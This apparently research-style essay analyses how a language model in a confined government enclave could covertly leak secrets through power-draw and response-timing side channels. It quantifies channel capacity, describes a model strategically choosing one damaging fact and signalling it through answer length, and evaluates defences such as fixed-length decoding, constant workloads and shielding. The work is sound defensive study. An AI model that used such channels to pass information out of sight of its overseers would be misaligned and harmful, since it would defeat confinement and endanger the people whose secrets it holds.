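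An accelerator can produce a stronger signal than a single processor core because its power draw can change by hundreds of watts when an answer begins or ends. But lifts and air conditioning also switch on for seconds or minutes at a time, so an observer at the panel would have to tell whether a drop in power came from an answer ending or a lift stopping.

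## How many bits could get through, and how much harm they could do

Noise at the electrical panel sets a limit, called the channel capacity, on how much an observer can learn from the model's answers, whatever method the two sides use.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define capacity in terms of uncertainty. Before looking at the meter, the observer does not know which signal the sender chose, and this uncertainty has a size in bits, H(X). After the reading, an uncertainty of H(X|Y) remains. The difference is the information that got through:

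I = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The sender cannot change the noise but can choose how often to use each signal. Capacity is the highest value of I that any such choice can produce.

If the sender has only two signals, such as a short answer and a long one, and the observer misreads each with probability p, the capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An observer who never misreads a signal gets one bit from each response, while one who misreads half of them gets nothing, because the readings are no better than coin tosses. Capacity falls quickly as misreadings increase, to 0.53 bits per response at 10 percent, 0.19 at 25 percent and 0.03 at 40 percent.

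For a signal that varies continuously, such as the voltage on a cable, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity in bits per second:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal can use, in hertz. S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Bandwidth limits how many independent values the sender can transmit each second, and S/N limits how much information each value can carry. In an example from MIRI, a cable with 10,000 hertz of usable bandwidth carries up to 10,000 bits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise. A signal 100 times as strong raises that limit only to about 67,000. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, capacity is almost proportional to S/N.

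For a language model, the main constraint is the bandwidth, B. Each hertz of bandwidth allows two independent values per second, so a sender that can change its signal once every 30 seconds has a bandwidth of 1/60 hertz. Even if its signal were 100 times as strong as the noise, the capacity would be only 0.11 bits per second. The program in PowerHammer reached 1,000 bits per second because it could change the load far more often.

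The theorem also implies that the length of one answer can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S is now the variance of the intended lengths and N the variance of the errors. For Qwen3-8B, with lengths from 100 to 400 tokens, S is at most 150² and N is about 65², so the limit is 1.33 bits per response, whichever of these lengths the model uses. The earlier estimate for two lengths, 0.92 bits, is more than two thirds of that limit.

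### A worked example

Suppose the model sends one of two signals with every response, and the observer misreads one signal in ten, the error rate estimated earlier for Qwen3-8B when queueing and prefill fluctuate by 2 seconds. Suppose also that the server handles a response every 30 seconds, as it would if ten analysts each asked a question every five minutes. The capacity is then 0.53 bits per response, or about 0.018 bits per second.

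At that rate, a 128-bit encryption key would take about two hours to send and a megabyte about 14 years. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take about a million years.

This estimate is only illustrative, because none of the inputs comes from an experiment in which a model tried to signal. The times also assume that analysts work 24 hours a day, and they depend heavily on the error rate. If the observer misread 40 percent of responses instead of 10, the key would take 37 hours to send, and at 45 percent it would take six days.

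Two hours is also the minimum time for sending the key. A noisy covert channel needs error-correcting codes to carry a message reliably, as *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out, and only long codes come close to capacity. A language model also starts each new conversation with only its weights and the prompt, so it has no record of which part of the key it has already sent. A single fact is much easier to send, because the model could give the same signal every time it read the relevant document.

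Capacity is a poor guide for a message that short because it describes the average rate over a very long one. In the example, the observer would be right nine times out of ten after a single response. If the model repeated the signal in five responses and the observer went with the majority, the observer would be right 99 percent of the time after two and a half minutes.

Moskowitz and Kang showed that even a channel with zero capacity can be dangerous. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is zero, but the first four bits still arrive without error in 15 units of time. They therefore proposed adding a "small message criterion" to any capacity limit, specifying how many bits a system may leak, in how much time, and how accurately.

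### Why accuracy is not a rate

Side-channel studies usually report how often an attacker guessed correctly, which does not measure how much information could be sent. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports both kinds of result. A cooperating program sent 20 bits per second, and an attacker could tell whether a language model had refused a request with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on refusals and on ordinary answers) of up to 95.5 percent.

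The 95.5 percent figure has no unit of time, and the number of bits it represents depends on how common refusals are. Suppose the attacker is wrong 4.5 percent of the time, whether or not the model refused. If the model refuses half of all requests, each observation provides 0.74 bits. If it refuses one request in 100, each observation provides only 0.04 bits, because someone who always guessed "not refused" would already be right 99 percent of the time.

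In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured both information in bits and accuracy on the same encrypted traffic. The task was to identify which of ten language models had produced a response. If all ten are equally likely, the traffic can reveal at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits about which model it was.

| Feature of the traffic | Estimated leak | Accuracy |
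|---|---|---|
| Data per burst of packets | 3.02 bits | 86.9% |
| Time between packets | 1.68 bits | 59.4% |
| Transmission rate | 1.25 bits | 31.7% |

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets an upper bound on the accuracy possible with a given number of bits. For 1.25 bits and ten options, the bound is about 64 percent, twice the classifier's accuracy. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute such gaps to the looseness of the bound and to errors in estimating the leak from limited data.

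These bits do not add up across responses, so 100 responses do not leak 302 bits. An observer who already knows which model is answering gains nothing by learning it again. The researchers also gave the classifier labelled traffic from all ten models, and an observer without that traffic would have a harder task.

Low accuracy can also hide a large leak, as *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017) found in work on identifying which website someone is visiting. Accuracy treats all wrong guesses the same, even if the attacker has ruled out most of the options. For example, two attackers choosing among 100 websites might each be right half the time. If one always narrows the list to two sites and then guesses, that attacker has learned 5.6 bits of information. If the other's mistakes are spread evenly over the 99 wrong sites, that attacker has learned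 only 2.3 bits.

With two equally likely options, the number of leaked bits limits the accuracy of a guess much more tightly. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), a leak of 0.1 bits allows an accuracy of at most about 68 percent. That is still enough of an improvement on a coin toss to help someone make a decision.

### Other people's requests as noise

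Researchers often test timing attacks on a server that handles one request at a time. The main security tests in *Mirage* (2026), a proposed defence against such attacks, use this setup because it sharpens the timing signal and so favours the attacker. Commercial servers normally process requests in batches, where unrelated requests add noise to the timing.

If the requests vary independently, their noise powers add up. Let S be the power of the signal in one answer, N₁ the noise from each unrelated request, N₀ the noise from everything else, and k the number of unrelated requests. Then

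S/N = S / (N₀ + kN₁)

Suppose N₀ is negligible and each unrelated request adds noise equal in power to the signal. With one such request, the Shannon–Hartley ceiling is 0.5 bits per value. With 100, it is 0.007 bits, about a seventieth as much.

The ministry's server is less busy than that, but some of its answers would still overlap, which the worked example ignores. If questions arrive at random, one every 30 seconds on average, and each answer takes 9 seconds, about 45 percent of the answers will overlap with another. An error rate of one in ten may therefore be too low an estimate for an observer who sees only the total power.

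Overlap can also distort the two signals differently. If the observer can see only whether the server is busy, another analyst's request can make a short answer look long, but not the reverse. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a similar case in a database where an update went through only if every user with a higher clearance approved it. A malicious program could signal to a user with a lower clearance by vetoing or approving an update. A veto always arrived correctly, but an approval was lost if anyone else vetoed the update. With 13 other users who each veto 5 percent of updates, an approval gets through only 51 percent of the time, and the capacity falls from 1 bit per update to 0.33.

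### When many copies act alike

This assumes that the other requests are unrelated to the signal. But in the ministry, every request goes to the same model. If something in the documents made the model more likely to write longer answers, its answers might get longer in many conversations at once, without any communication between them.

When m answers change in the same direction, their signals add, so the combined signal has m² times the power of one. The noise power from k unrelated requests grows only in proportion to k. Ten answers that change together among 100 unrelated requests are therefore as visible as one answer beside a single unrelated request. All ten would carry the same message, so the observer would get a clearer signal but not ten times as many bits.

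In the worked example, the server handles 120 responses an hour. If answers average 250 tokens with a standard deviation of 65, and questions arrive at random, the hourly total averages 30,000 tokens with a standard deviation of about 2,800. Most of that variation comes from the number of questions. Making one answer 10 percent longer adds 25 tokens, which nobody could detect in the total. Making every answer 10 percent longer adds 3,000.

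An observer who measured the total perfectly and knew what was normal would still misread the signal in about three hours out of ten. Over an eight-hour day, the signal would accumulate faster than the noise, and the observer would misread about one day in 15. Even a small change to every answer could therefore reveal one yes-or-no fact per day.

However, that estimate treats the questions as independent from one hour to the next. If the analysts spend Tuesday on a difficult problem, all of Tuesday's answers may be longer, and averaging over the day will not remove the effect. It is also unknown whether copies of a model would change their answers in the same way after reading the same fact.

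### What the observer has to know

The observer has to suspect that the model is signalling, as well as know what a long answer stands for. Suppose an observer thinks a fact has a 50 percent chance of being true and knows that a long answer would mean yes. With the error rate in the worked example, one long answer raises that estimate to 90 percent if the observer is sure that the model is signalling. If the observer thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that it is, and long and short answers are otherwise equally common, the estimate rises to only 54 percent. Five long answers in a row would raise it to 76 percent, though a run of difficult questions might also produce them.

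Two parties can sometimes reach a convention without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that people who need to make matching choices often settle on an option that stands out to both of them. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models do this well in coordination games, but also preliminary work suggesting that agents' success in finding compatible ways to communicate depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. An outsider who wrote some of the ministry's documents would have material in common with the model. Otherwise, the two would have to settle independently on the same fact, the same feature of the workload and the same meaning for it.

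In *Sandboxed AI models secretly talk via GPU rounding errors*, Downing (2026) reported a laboratory study in which models on the same inference server passed information to each other without a network or shared files. The receiver was also on the server, so the study does not show what someone at the building's electrical panel could learn.

### Rates that defenders have accepted

Some defenders have tolerated slow covert channels because stopping them completely would cost too much. The Orange Book, a 1985 US Defense Department standard for secure computers, includes *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which classed channels above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Wherever possible, the system also had to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed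 1 bit in ten seconds.

The guideline calls these rates bandwidths. Moskowitz and Kang objected to the term because bandwidth in the Shannon–Hartley theorem is a range of frequencies and only one of the factors that determine capacity.

In a May 2026 analysis, MIRI accepts a much higher rate, several thousand bits per second. The analysis considers a possible international AI agreement under which inspectors would monitor a data centre's network connections and limit other channels with enclosures, filters and jamming. The operator might try to train a model secretly across several sites, run an undeclared model or smuggle out a model's parameters, all of which require moving a lot of data. MIRI calculates that sending a 70-billion-parameter model at 5,000 bits per second would take over three years, and argues that such rates are useless for the usual way of training one model across several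 sites.

The table shows how long four messages would take at these rates, assuming the channel runs at full capacity all the time.

| Message | 0.1 bits/s (Orange Book recording threshold) | 1 bit/s (Orange Book acceptable limit) | 100 bits/s (Orange Book "high" rate) | 5,000 bits/s (MIRI example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no fact | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
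| 128-bit key | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| One megabyte | 2.5 years | 3 months | 22 hours | 27 minutes |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 177,000 years | 17,700 years | 177 years | 3.5 years |

The rate in the worked example, 0.018 bits per second, is less than a fifth of the lowest threshold, so the ministry would not need to record the use of such a channel under the Orange Book's guideline. That makes sense if the ministry is mainly worried about the theft of an archive, but much less sense for an encryption key, which a channel at the "acceptable" limit could send in about two minutes.

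MIRI does not suggest that its limit would protect short secrets. It contrasts monitoring a data centre with ordinary computer security, where a defender may lose a secret through a single failure. In MIRI's scenario, the operator loses if it is caught even once. MIRI also leaves out some channels, including heat, because their low frequencies already limit the data rate. The ministry cannot dismiss these channels for that reason if a few bits would do serious damage.

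### One bit about a military operation

Suppose one of the ministry's documents reveals whether an army brigade will cross a border before Friday, and a foreign government has access to the building's electrical panel. At any rate in the table, the model could pass on the answer within ten seconds. The slower channel in the worked example would need one response for 90 percent accuracy and five for 99 percent. Limiting the rate would do almost nothing to protect this fact if the model tried to signal it and the foreign government knew how to read the signal.

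Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem. Lampson's fallback of limiting a channel's capacity works reasonably well against an ordinary program, which does not single out the most damaging part of a confidential record. A strategic sender can work out which fact would do the most harm and use the whole channel to send it. If the receiver can also work out which fact that is, the sender only has to transmit whether it is true.

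Schroeder de Witt accepts that the older limits on information are correct, but argues that limiting the number of bits does not limit the damage. Other researchers had already separated the two by measuring a leak by its value to an attacker. In Schroeder de Witt's version, the sender also chooses which information to leak, and can base that choice on knowledge that the people guarding the system may not have.

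This could be described as just data compression, with common knowledge as a codebook that both sides already have. Schroeder de Witt largely agrees, but argues that the danger lies in what a strategic sender chooses to keep. Such a sender can discard everything except the one fact that matters, whereas an ordinary compression program tries to preserve as much of a file as possible.

How much the foreign government learns also depends on what it believed beforehand. If it thought there was a 5 percent chance that the brigade would move, a single "yes" in the worked example would raise its estimate to only 32 percent. Most such readings would be false alarms, because the brigade usually stays where it is and the observer misreads one signal in ten. Three "yes" readings in a row would raise the estimate to 97 percent. If satellite photographs already showed the brigade at the border, the signal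 might add very little. The harm also depends on whether the foreign government could still move its own forces before Friday.

The argument for tolerating low rates and the argument about strategic senders mostly concern different secrets. A limit of a few thousand bits per second makes it impractical to steal a large model, but protecting the brigade's plans would require a limit on the total number of bits that get out before Friday. The strategic argument is also conceptual. It shows that one bit could be enough, but not that a language model can choose the right fact and signal it through its workload to someone who understands the signal.

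### When a capacity limit does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions and argues that at least one must hold before a limit on capacity can support a conclusion about harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available, which is the receiver's uncertainty about that fact in bits.

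If the ministry's model leaks only by accident, for example because hard questions get longer answers, the sender is not strategic. The leak could still matter, but nothing would steer it towards the brigade. The experiments on length and power described so far are all consistent with an accidental leak, but they do not rule out a strategic one. Schroeder de Witt argues that nobody can fully specify or certify how a learned system will behave.

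The condition on shared knowledge is harder for the ministry to assess. If a file contains hundreds of facts that an enemy would like to know, an outsider who sees only a long answer can't tell which one it concerns, and that would protect the brigade's plans. But if every newspaper is asking whether the brigade will cross the border, the model and the foreign government may both realise that this is the fact that matters. Both would still have to assume that the same signal means yes.

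The capacity condition is easy to meet when the harm depends on a large amount of data. At the rate in the worked example, a gigabyte of engineering drawings would take more than 14,000 years to send, and the first few bits would be useless. By contrast, a yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and less if the receiver already has a good idea of the answer. If the receiver gives the brigade's move a prior probability of 5 percent, its entropy is 0.29 bits.

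Keeping the capacity below the entropy may not be enough, because it only prevents the receiver from being certain. A receiver who starts with a 50 percent chance of being right can reach 89 percent accuracy with half a bit of information. To keep accuracy below about 68 percent, the ministry would have to hold the total leak to 0.1 bits.

That total covers every response in which the model could send the fact, so the limit on each response is extremely strict. At one response every 30 seconds, the server produces 1,000 responses in a little over eight hours. To stay within the total, each could leak at most 0.0001 bits, so the observer would have to misread at least 49.4 percent of them. To protect this one fact, the ministry would have to keep long and short answers almost indistinguishable from outside the room until Friday.

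## Ways to hide or flatten the variation, and what they cost

### Answers of a fixed size

The most direct way to stop a model from signalling through length is to make every answer the same length. The server has to keep decoding after a short answer ends, because if it only padded the text with blank space, the accelerator would go idle early and the drop in power draw would be measurable at the power cable. To keep decoding, the server can ignore the end token, as engineers do in benchmarks, run a fixed number of steps, and show the analyst only the text before the end token.

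The fixed number has to include hidden reasoning, or the model could still vary how much it reasons. Speculative decoding has to be off, because it makes the number of steps depend on how predictable the text is. A dense model also suits this defence better than a mixture-of-experts model, which might use different experts for filler text than for real text.

Suppose answers average 250 tokens and the server runs 450 decoding steps for each one, cutting off any answer that is longer. It then does 80 percent more decoding. At 20 milliseconds per step and 300 watts, the 200 extra steps for an average answer use 1,200 joules. With 120 answers an hour, that adds an average of 40 watts.

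Rounding answer lengths up to one of several sizes adds less overhead but protects much less. With sizes of 250 and 500 tokens, Qwen3-8B could aim for 100 or 400 tokens as before, and about 99% of its answers would be rounded to the intended size. Rounding removes only the finer distinctions that a model with more precise control over its output length could use.

### Release at fixed times

On a commercial service, an observer may see only when an answer arrives, so the server can hide how long the answer took by holding it back. With the timings used earlier, a 100-token answer takes 3 seconds and a 400-token answer takes 9. If the server releases answers only at multiples of 10 seconds after accepting the question, both arrive after 10 seconds and look the same. This delays the short answer by 7 seconds and the long one by 1, an average of 4 seconds if they are equally common.

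A random delay with the same average hides far less. If the server adds between 0 and 8 seconds, short answers arrive after 3 to 11 seconds and long ones after 9 to 17. Only arrivals between 9 and 11 seconds are ambiguous, so the observer can classify three in four answers with certainty.

Longer random delays hide a single answer better, but they average out if the model repeats its signal. A random delay of 0 to 60 seconds has a standard deviation of 17 seconds. Over 100 answers, the average delay has a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds, while short and long answers still differ by 6 seconds. An observer who compared the average response time with the midpoint between the values expected for short and long answers would misread the signal about one time in 25. If answers are released only at fixed marks, repetition doesn't help the observer, because short and long answers released at the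 same mark have identical timing.

Fixed marks also limit what the observer can learn when answers vary more. If the longest answer takes 30 seconds, answers can arrive only after 10, 20 or 30 seconds, so the timing of each carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, however good the observer's clock is. Without the marks, an observer who could time answers to a tenth of a second could distinguish nearly 300 arrival times, or about 8 bits. A model could still send one bit by aiming for 200 or 700 tokens, since the longer answer would miss the first mark, but capping answers at 450 tokens would prevent this.

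The marks have to be timed from the moment the server accepts the question. If they fall at fixed clock times and questions arrive at any time, a 3-second answer misses the next mark 30 percent of the time and a 9-second answer misses it 90 percent of the time. An observer who knew when the question arrived could identify the answer in 60 percent of cases. The server can prevent this by also accepting questions only at marks.

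### Predictive mitigation

A good interval is hard to choose when nobody knows in advance how long the answers will take. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a "mitigator" that predicts when a program's outputs will be ready and holds each one until its scheduled time. The timing leaks information only when an output is late and the schedule has to change. The paper shows that this method can keep the leak below any chosen limit, though it reduces performance.

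The ministry could start with 10-second intervals and double the interval permanently whenever an answer isn't ready. If no answer can take more than 80 seconds, the interval can double only three times. Over 1,000 answers, the timing reveals only which answers caused the doublings. There are about 168 million possibilities, so the total leak is at most about 27 bits. Rounding each response time separately to one of eight marks could leak up to 3 bits per answer, or 3,000 bits in all.

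A limit of 27 bits would leave at least 100 bits of a 128-bit encryption key unknown. It would not protect the brigade's plans, because the model could cause a doubling if the brigade is going to move and avoid one if it isn't. A limit on the total also gives little assurance about any particular document. If every routine summary is on time and one file always produces a late one, the first doubling would identify that file. After three doublings, analysts would wait 80 seconds for even a one-line answer.

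Timing defences also need tests on real machines. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations of two timing channels on seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, because formal analysis could not yet deal with timing. One defence they tested was to release a server's responses at fixed times.

### AgenticOS

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which AI agents never open network connections themselves. An agent requests a specific action, such as fetching a document, and a gateway carries out the action if the agent's declared task allows it. The system groups requests into fixed time windows and sends output in fixed-size blocks, filling incomplete blocks with random data. In sensitive settings, outputs must also follow a template.

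Zhao and colleagues accept that some covert channels would remain, such as whether an agent makes a request or which of two equally good summaries it chooses. They aim to make these channels slow and easy to monitor, which protects archives better than it protects a single damaging fact. They expect the fixed windows to add delay but haven't measured how much, because AgenticOS is a conceptual design.

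The design assumes an attacker who can run any code inside the agent's compartment, a much stronger sender than the ministry's model. However, the padding happens at the gateway, so the accelerator does the same work as before, and someone measuring its power draw would see the same variation.

### A constant workload

The ministry could guard against signaling through the power cable by running the accelerator on a fixed schedule. It would divide the day into 10-second slots and run one request in each, always with 450 decode steps. If no analyst is waiting, the server would run a dummy request with a prompt of the same length. The dummy requests would also hide how many questions the analysts ask. Without them, a model could give an incomplete answer to provoke a follow-up question, and the extra request would be visible outside.

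If analysts asked two questions a minute at random moments, an analyst would wait an average of 7.5 seconds for a slot and another 10 seconds for the answer. The accelerator would decode day and night. At 300 watts above its idle draw, it would use about 2,600 extra kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly $400 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

This is a form of Lampson's masking, because the server alone sets how long the hardware works. The text could still slightly affect how much power the hardware draws in each step.

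### Shared machines and telemetry

A spy program has to share something with the model's server, such as memory, an accelerator or a power sensor. A dedicated machine keeps other users' programs out, but its owner pays for capacity that may sit idle. Partitioning one accelerator between several users is cheaper but less secure. Fu and colleagues describe one attack that infers the length of a model's text through memory effects that cross partitions. Another attack identifies the model by measuring data traffic on a shared link.

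Access to power and temperature readings is easy to restrict. *Energon* (2025) used these readings from an accelerator to infer design details of a transformer, such as its number of attention heads. Even users with only a virtual share of the chip can see them. The researchers reported the problem to Nvidia, which, according to Fu and colleagues, then recommended disabling telemetry on partitioned accelerators and in confidential computing, where the hardware protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine.

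Restricting access to power readings has a precedent in ordinary processors. Linux did so after an attack called PLATYPUS recovered encryption keys from readings that any user could access.

Operators need telemetry to find faults and manage cooling, so limiting it to administrators is more practical than switching it off. Either way, a spy program could still time accesses to shared memory. Fu and colleagues cite one attack of this kind that recognised other customers' AI workloads with over 99 percent accuracy. Restricting telemetry also does not affect a meter attached to the power cable.

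No outsider has an account on the ministry's server, but copies of its readings might leave the room in maintenance logs or on an energy dashboard. A second-by-second log of accelerator power would show an outsider much more than measurements of the building's power supply. The ministry can keep such logs inside at almost no cost.

### Smoothing the power draw

Large data centres already have a reason to flatten their power draw. Training causes swings that can reach tens of megawatts and, at certain frequencies, can damage generators. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, compares three ways to reduce these swings.

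| Method | How it works | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Software runs extra calculations when the accelerator's activity drops | Training slows by less than 5%; wasted energy; processor time for constant monitoring | Short dips while the software reacts |
| Power floor | The chip burns extra power to stay above a set level | 10.5% more energy in a simulation with the floor at 90% of rated power | Swings of at least 20% of rated power |
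| Energy storage in the rack | Storage charges when demand is low and discharges when it is high | Extra equipment and space | Slow changes, including the start and end of a job |

The power floor on Nvidia's GB200 also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected life reasonable compared with an accelerator's typical five years. But Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that the built-in smoothing in newer Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use. Oracle adopted filler software as one of its measures.

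According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the later GB300 limits power, stores energy and deliberately burns power. A power limit alone would not hide much, because a chip that reaches its limit typically lowers its clock speed, which turns a difference in power into a difference in time.

### Why grid smoothing would not hide an answer

Grid operators care about faster power swings than the ones that matter here. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 hertz as an example of the range that an electricity company might want a data centre to control. The swings in their training data were mostly between 0.2 and 3 hertz. The ministry's server produces one answer every 30 seconds, or 0.033 hertz, which is below both ranges.

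For example, suppose storage averages the server's draw over 10 seconds. By the averaging formula used earlier for meters, this removes a fluctuation that repeats every 10 seconds but preserves 83 percent of one that repeats every 30 seconds. Averaging also blurs the start and end of each answer, but a long answer still uses more energy than a short one.

The permitted swings are also far larger than the change in power from one answer. In one of Choukse and colleagues' examples, a 100-megawatt training job may vary by 10 megawatts, about 33,000 times the 300 watts that an answer might add. Newer designs such as *EasyRider* (2026) and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) are also meant for training. A site that only runs inference lacks those repeated swings, so its operator has less reason to buy this equipment.

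The ministry could set the floor on the same equipment to 90 percent of rated power, which would cover both prefill and decode. But the floor switches off after a set period without work, and the drop in power would reveal when the last answer ended. With questions arriving at random every 30 seconds on average, a two-minute period would cover all but about 2 percent of the gaps, if the chip allows a setting that long. To cover every gap, including nights, the floor would have to stay on permanently.

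This would increase the ministry's power use proportionally much more than a training site's, because accelerators at a training site already run near full power. For example, a chip rated at 1,000 watts might draw 500 watts during decode and 200 when idle. If it decodes for 5 seconds in every 30, it averages 250 watts. A permanent floor at 900 watts would raise that average to 900 watts, or 3.6 times as much.

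Storage wastes less energy but only postpones the signal. A 400-token answer uses 1,800 joules, or half a watt-hour, more than a 100-token one, which even a small battery can supply. But the battery has to recharge, so if longer answers use an extra 40 watt-hours over a day, the building must eventually supply them. The ministry can hide this by charging the battery at a constant rate, high enough for the busiest day, and running the surplus through a heater.

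Choukse and colleagues tested whether their methods met the needs of the grid, but not whether an observer could still work out what the accelerators were doing.

### Filters, shielding and jamming

The defence that MIRI proposed in May 2026 encloses groups of eight server racks in sheet metal. Cables, air and cooling water pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends, and filters on the power cables block fast signals. Jammers inside the enclosure produce radio noise whose exact pattern only the inspectors know, so their sensors can subtract it and still detect a hidden transmitter.

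MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. This estimate assumes mass production for worldwide use and excludes guards and inspections. MIRI found the price of power filters especially hard to predict. Taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time. The proposal is based on a three-week survey, and MIRI expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on it.

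The proposal is meant for the international agreement described earlier, under which a few thousand bits per second may escape. Its defences mainly block fast signals, so they might not stop a language model, even though a model is a much weaker sender than an operator with hidden transmitters.

A power filter has to let through the mains current, which alternates 50 or 60 times per second. MIRI notes that practical filters also pass frequencies at least ten times higher. Generating an answer raises the current slightly for a few seconds, and the filter lets that slow change through too. MIRI estimates that adding noise to the cable could reduce the remaining capacity to tens of bits per second, which is still at least 500 times the rate in the ministry's worked example.

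Drowning out such a slow signal with noise would take far more power than the 300 watts a constant workload needs. To limit each answer to 0.0001 bits, as the brigade example required, the noise would have to be about 85 times as large as the signal. Answers of 100 and 400 tokens use 600 and 2,400 joules, so if they are equally common, the signal has a standard deviation of 900 joules. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation of about 76,000 joules in every 30-second period, or 2.5 kilowatts. A heater that randomly switches on and off would not work, because the observer could see which state it was in and subtract its power draw. The load would have to vary continuously and unpredictably, and its average would have to be several times 2.5 kilowatts to leave room for the swings.

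### What security standards require

The strictest published requirements are probably those in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states from stealing an advanced AI model. The standard calls for a network with no outside connections, in rooms with radio shielding and power conditioning "to prevent power-line analysis". Servers that hold the most sensitive models also need shielded racks. Two authorised people must be present in these rooms at all times.

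Power conditioning is the requirement most relevant to the ministry's problem. How well it would hide an answer lasting several seconds depends on how much energy the equipment can store, or on whether it keeps the total load constant.

The standard also requires hardware that limits how much data can leave the servers holding the model. Thiergart and colleagues base this limit on the model's size, which they assume is much larger than any output the servers need to send, so the limit would protect the model's weights but not a short secret. They suggest removing hidden reasoning from answers before they are sent, which reduces the outgoing data but not the work the accelerator has already done.

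The first version, a preliminary draft published in March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, and note that defences against states would also help with this. They include no measures specific to misaligned models, but expect later versions to address such models more directly.

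The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed how well widely used standards suit data centres that train advanced models. It found that the standards rarely recommend enough protection against signals leaking from equipment, except in classified settings.

In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), also known as SP 800-239. It is voluntary for private companies and covers access, management, computation and data storage. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft leaves the building, power and cooling to a related project. The draft therefore does not cover the point where the ministry's cable passes through the wall.

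### What a small enclave can afford

A constant workload is practical for the ministry because it has few users and can leave most of its server's capacity unused. A commercial service can't do the same, because it depends on processing many requests together. If answers averaged 250 tokens and each had to run for 2,000 steps to match the longest, the service would need eight times as much decoding.

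Flattening the power draw of a whole data centre also takes a lot of energy. Keeping the 240-server site that Wilkins and colleagues simulated at two standard deviations above its average draw would use another 160 kilowatts, or about 1.4 million kilowatt-hours a year, and occasional peaks would still exceed that level. At large sites, variation from other servers may partly hide a signal, and the equipment they buy for the grid will at least remove fast signals.

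The ministry should begin with the measures that cost least: a dense model on a dedicated machine, no speculative decoding, and no power logs that leave the room. The constant workload would come next, and a battery could then smooth the short dips between slots. Sheet metal around a single rack is also affordable, but it is useful mainly if the ministry suspects hidden transmitters in its servers. Power filters may cost more per rack than MIRI's estimate, because manufacturers currently make most of them to order. Destroying racks to inspect them makes sense only for an organisation with many more racks than the ministry has.

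SL5 would be a large project for a small organisation starting from nothing. But its building requirements draw on US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, and a defence ministry may already have a similar room.

The ministry can also test its defences without knowing whether the model would ever try to signal. It can tell the model to write short answers in some slots and long ones in others, then check whether a meter at its own electrical panel can distinguish them. A sensor on the accelerator's cable, like the one Kimpson used, would make the test stricter. A short test would reveal large mistakes, such as a server that goes idle early. Confirming that an observer misreads at least 49.4 percent of answers, the threshold in the brigade example, would take about 54,000 answers, or just over six days of 10-second slots.
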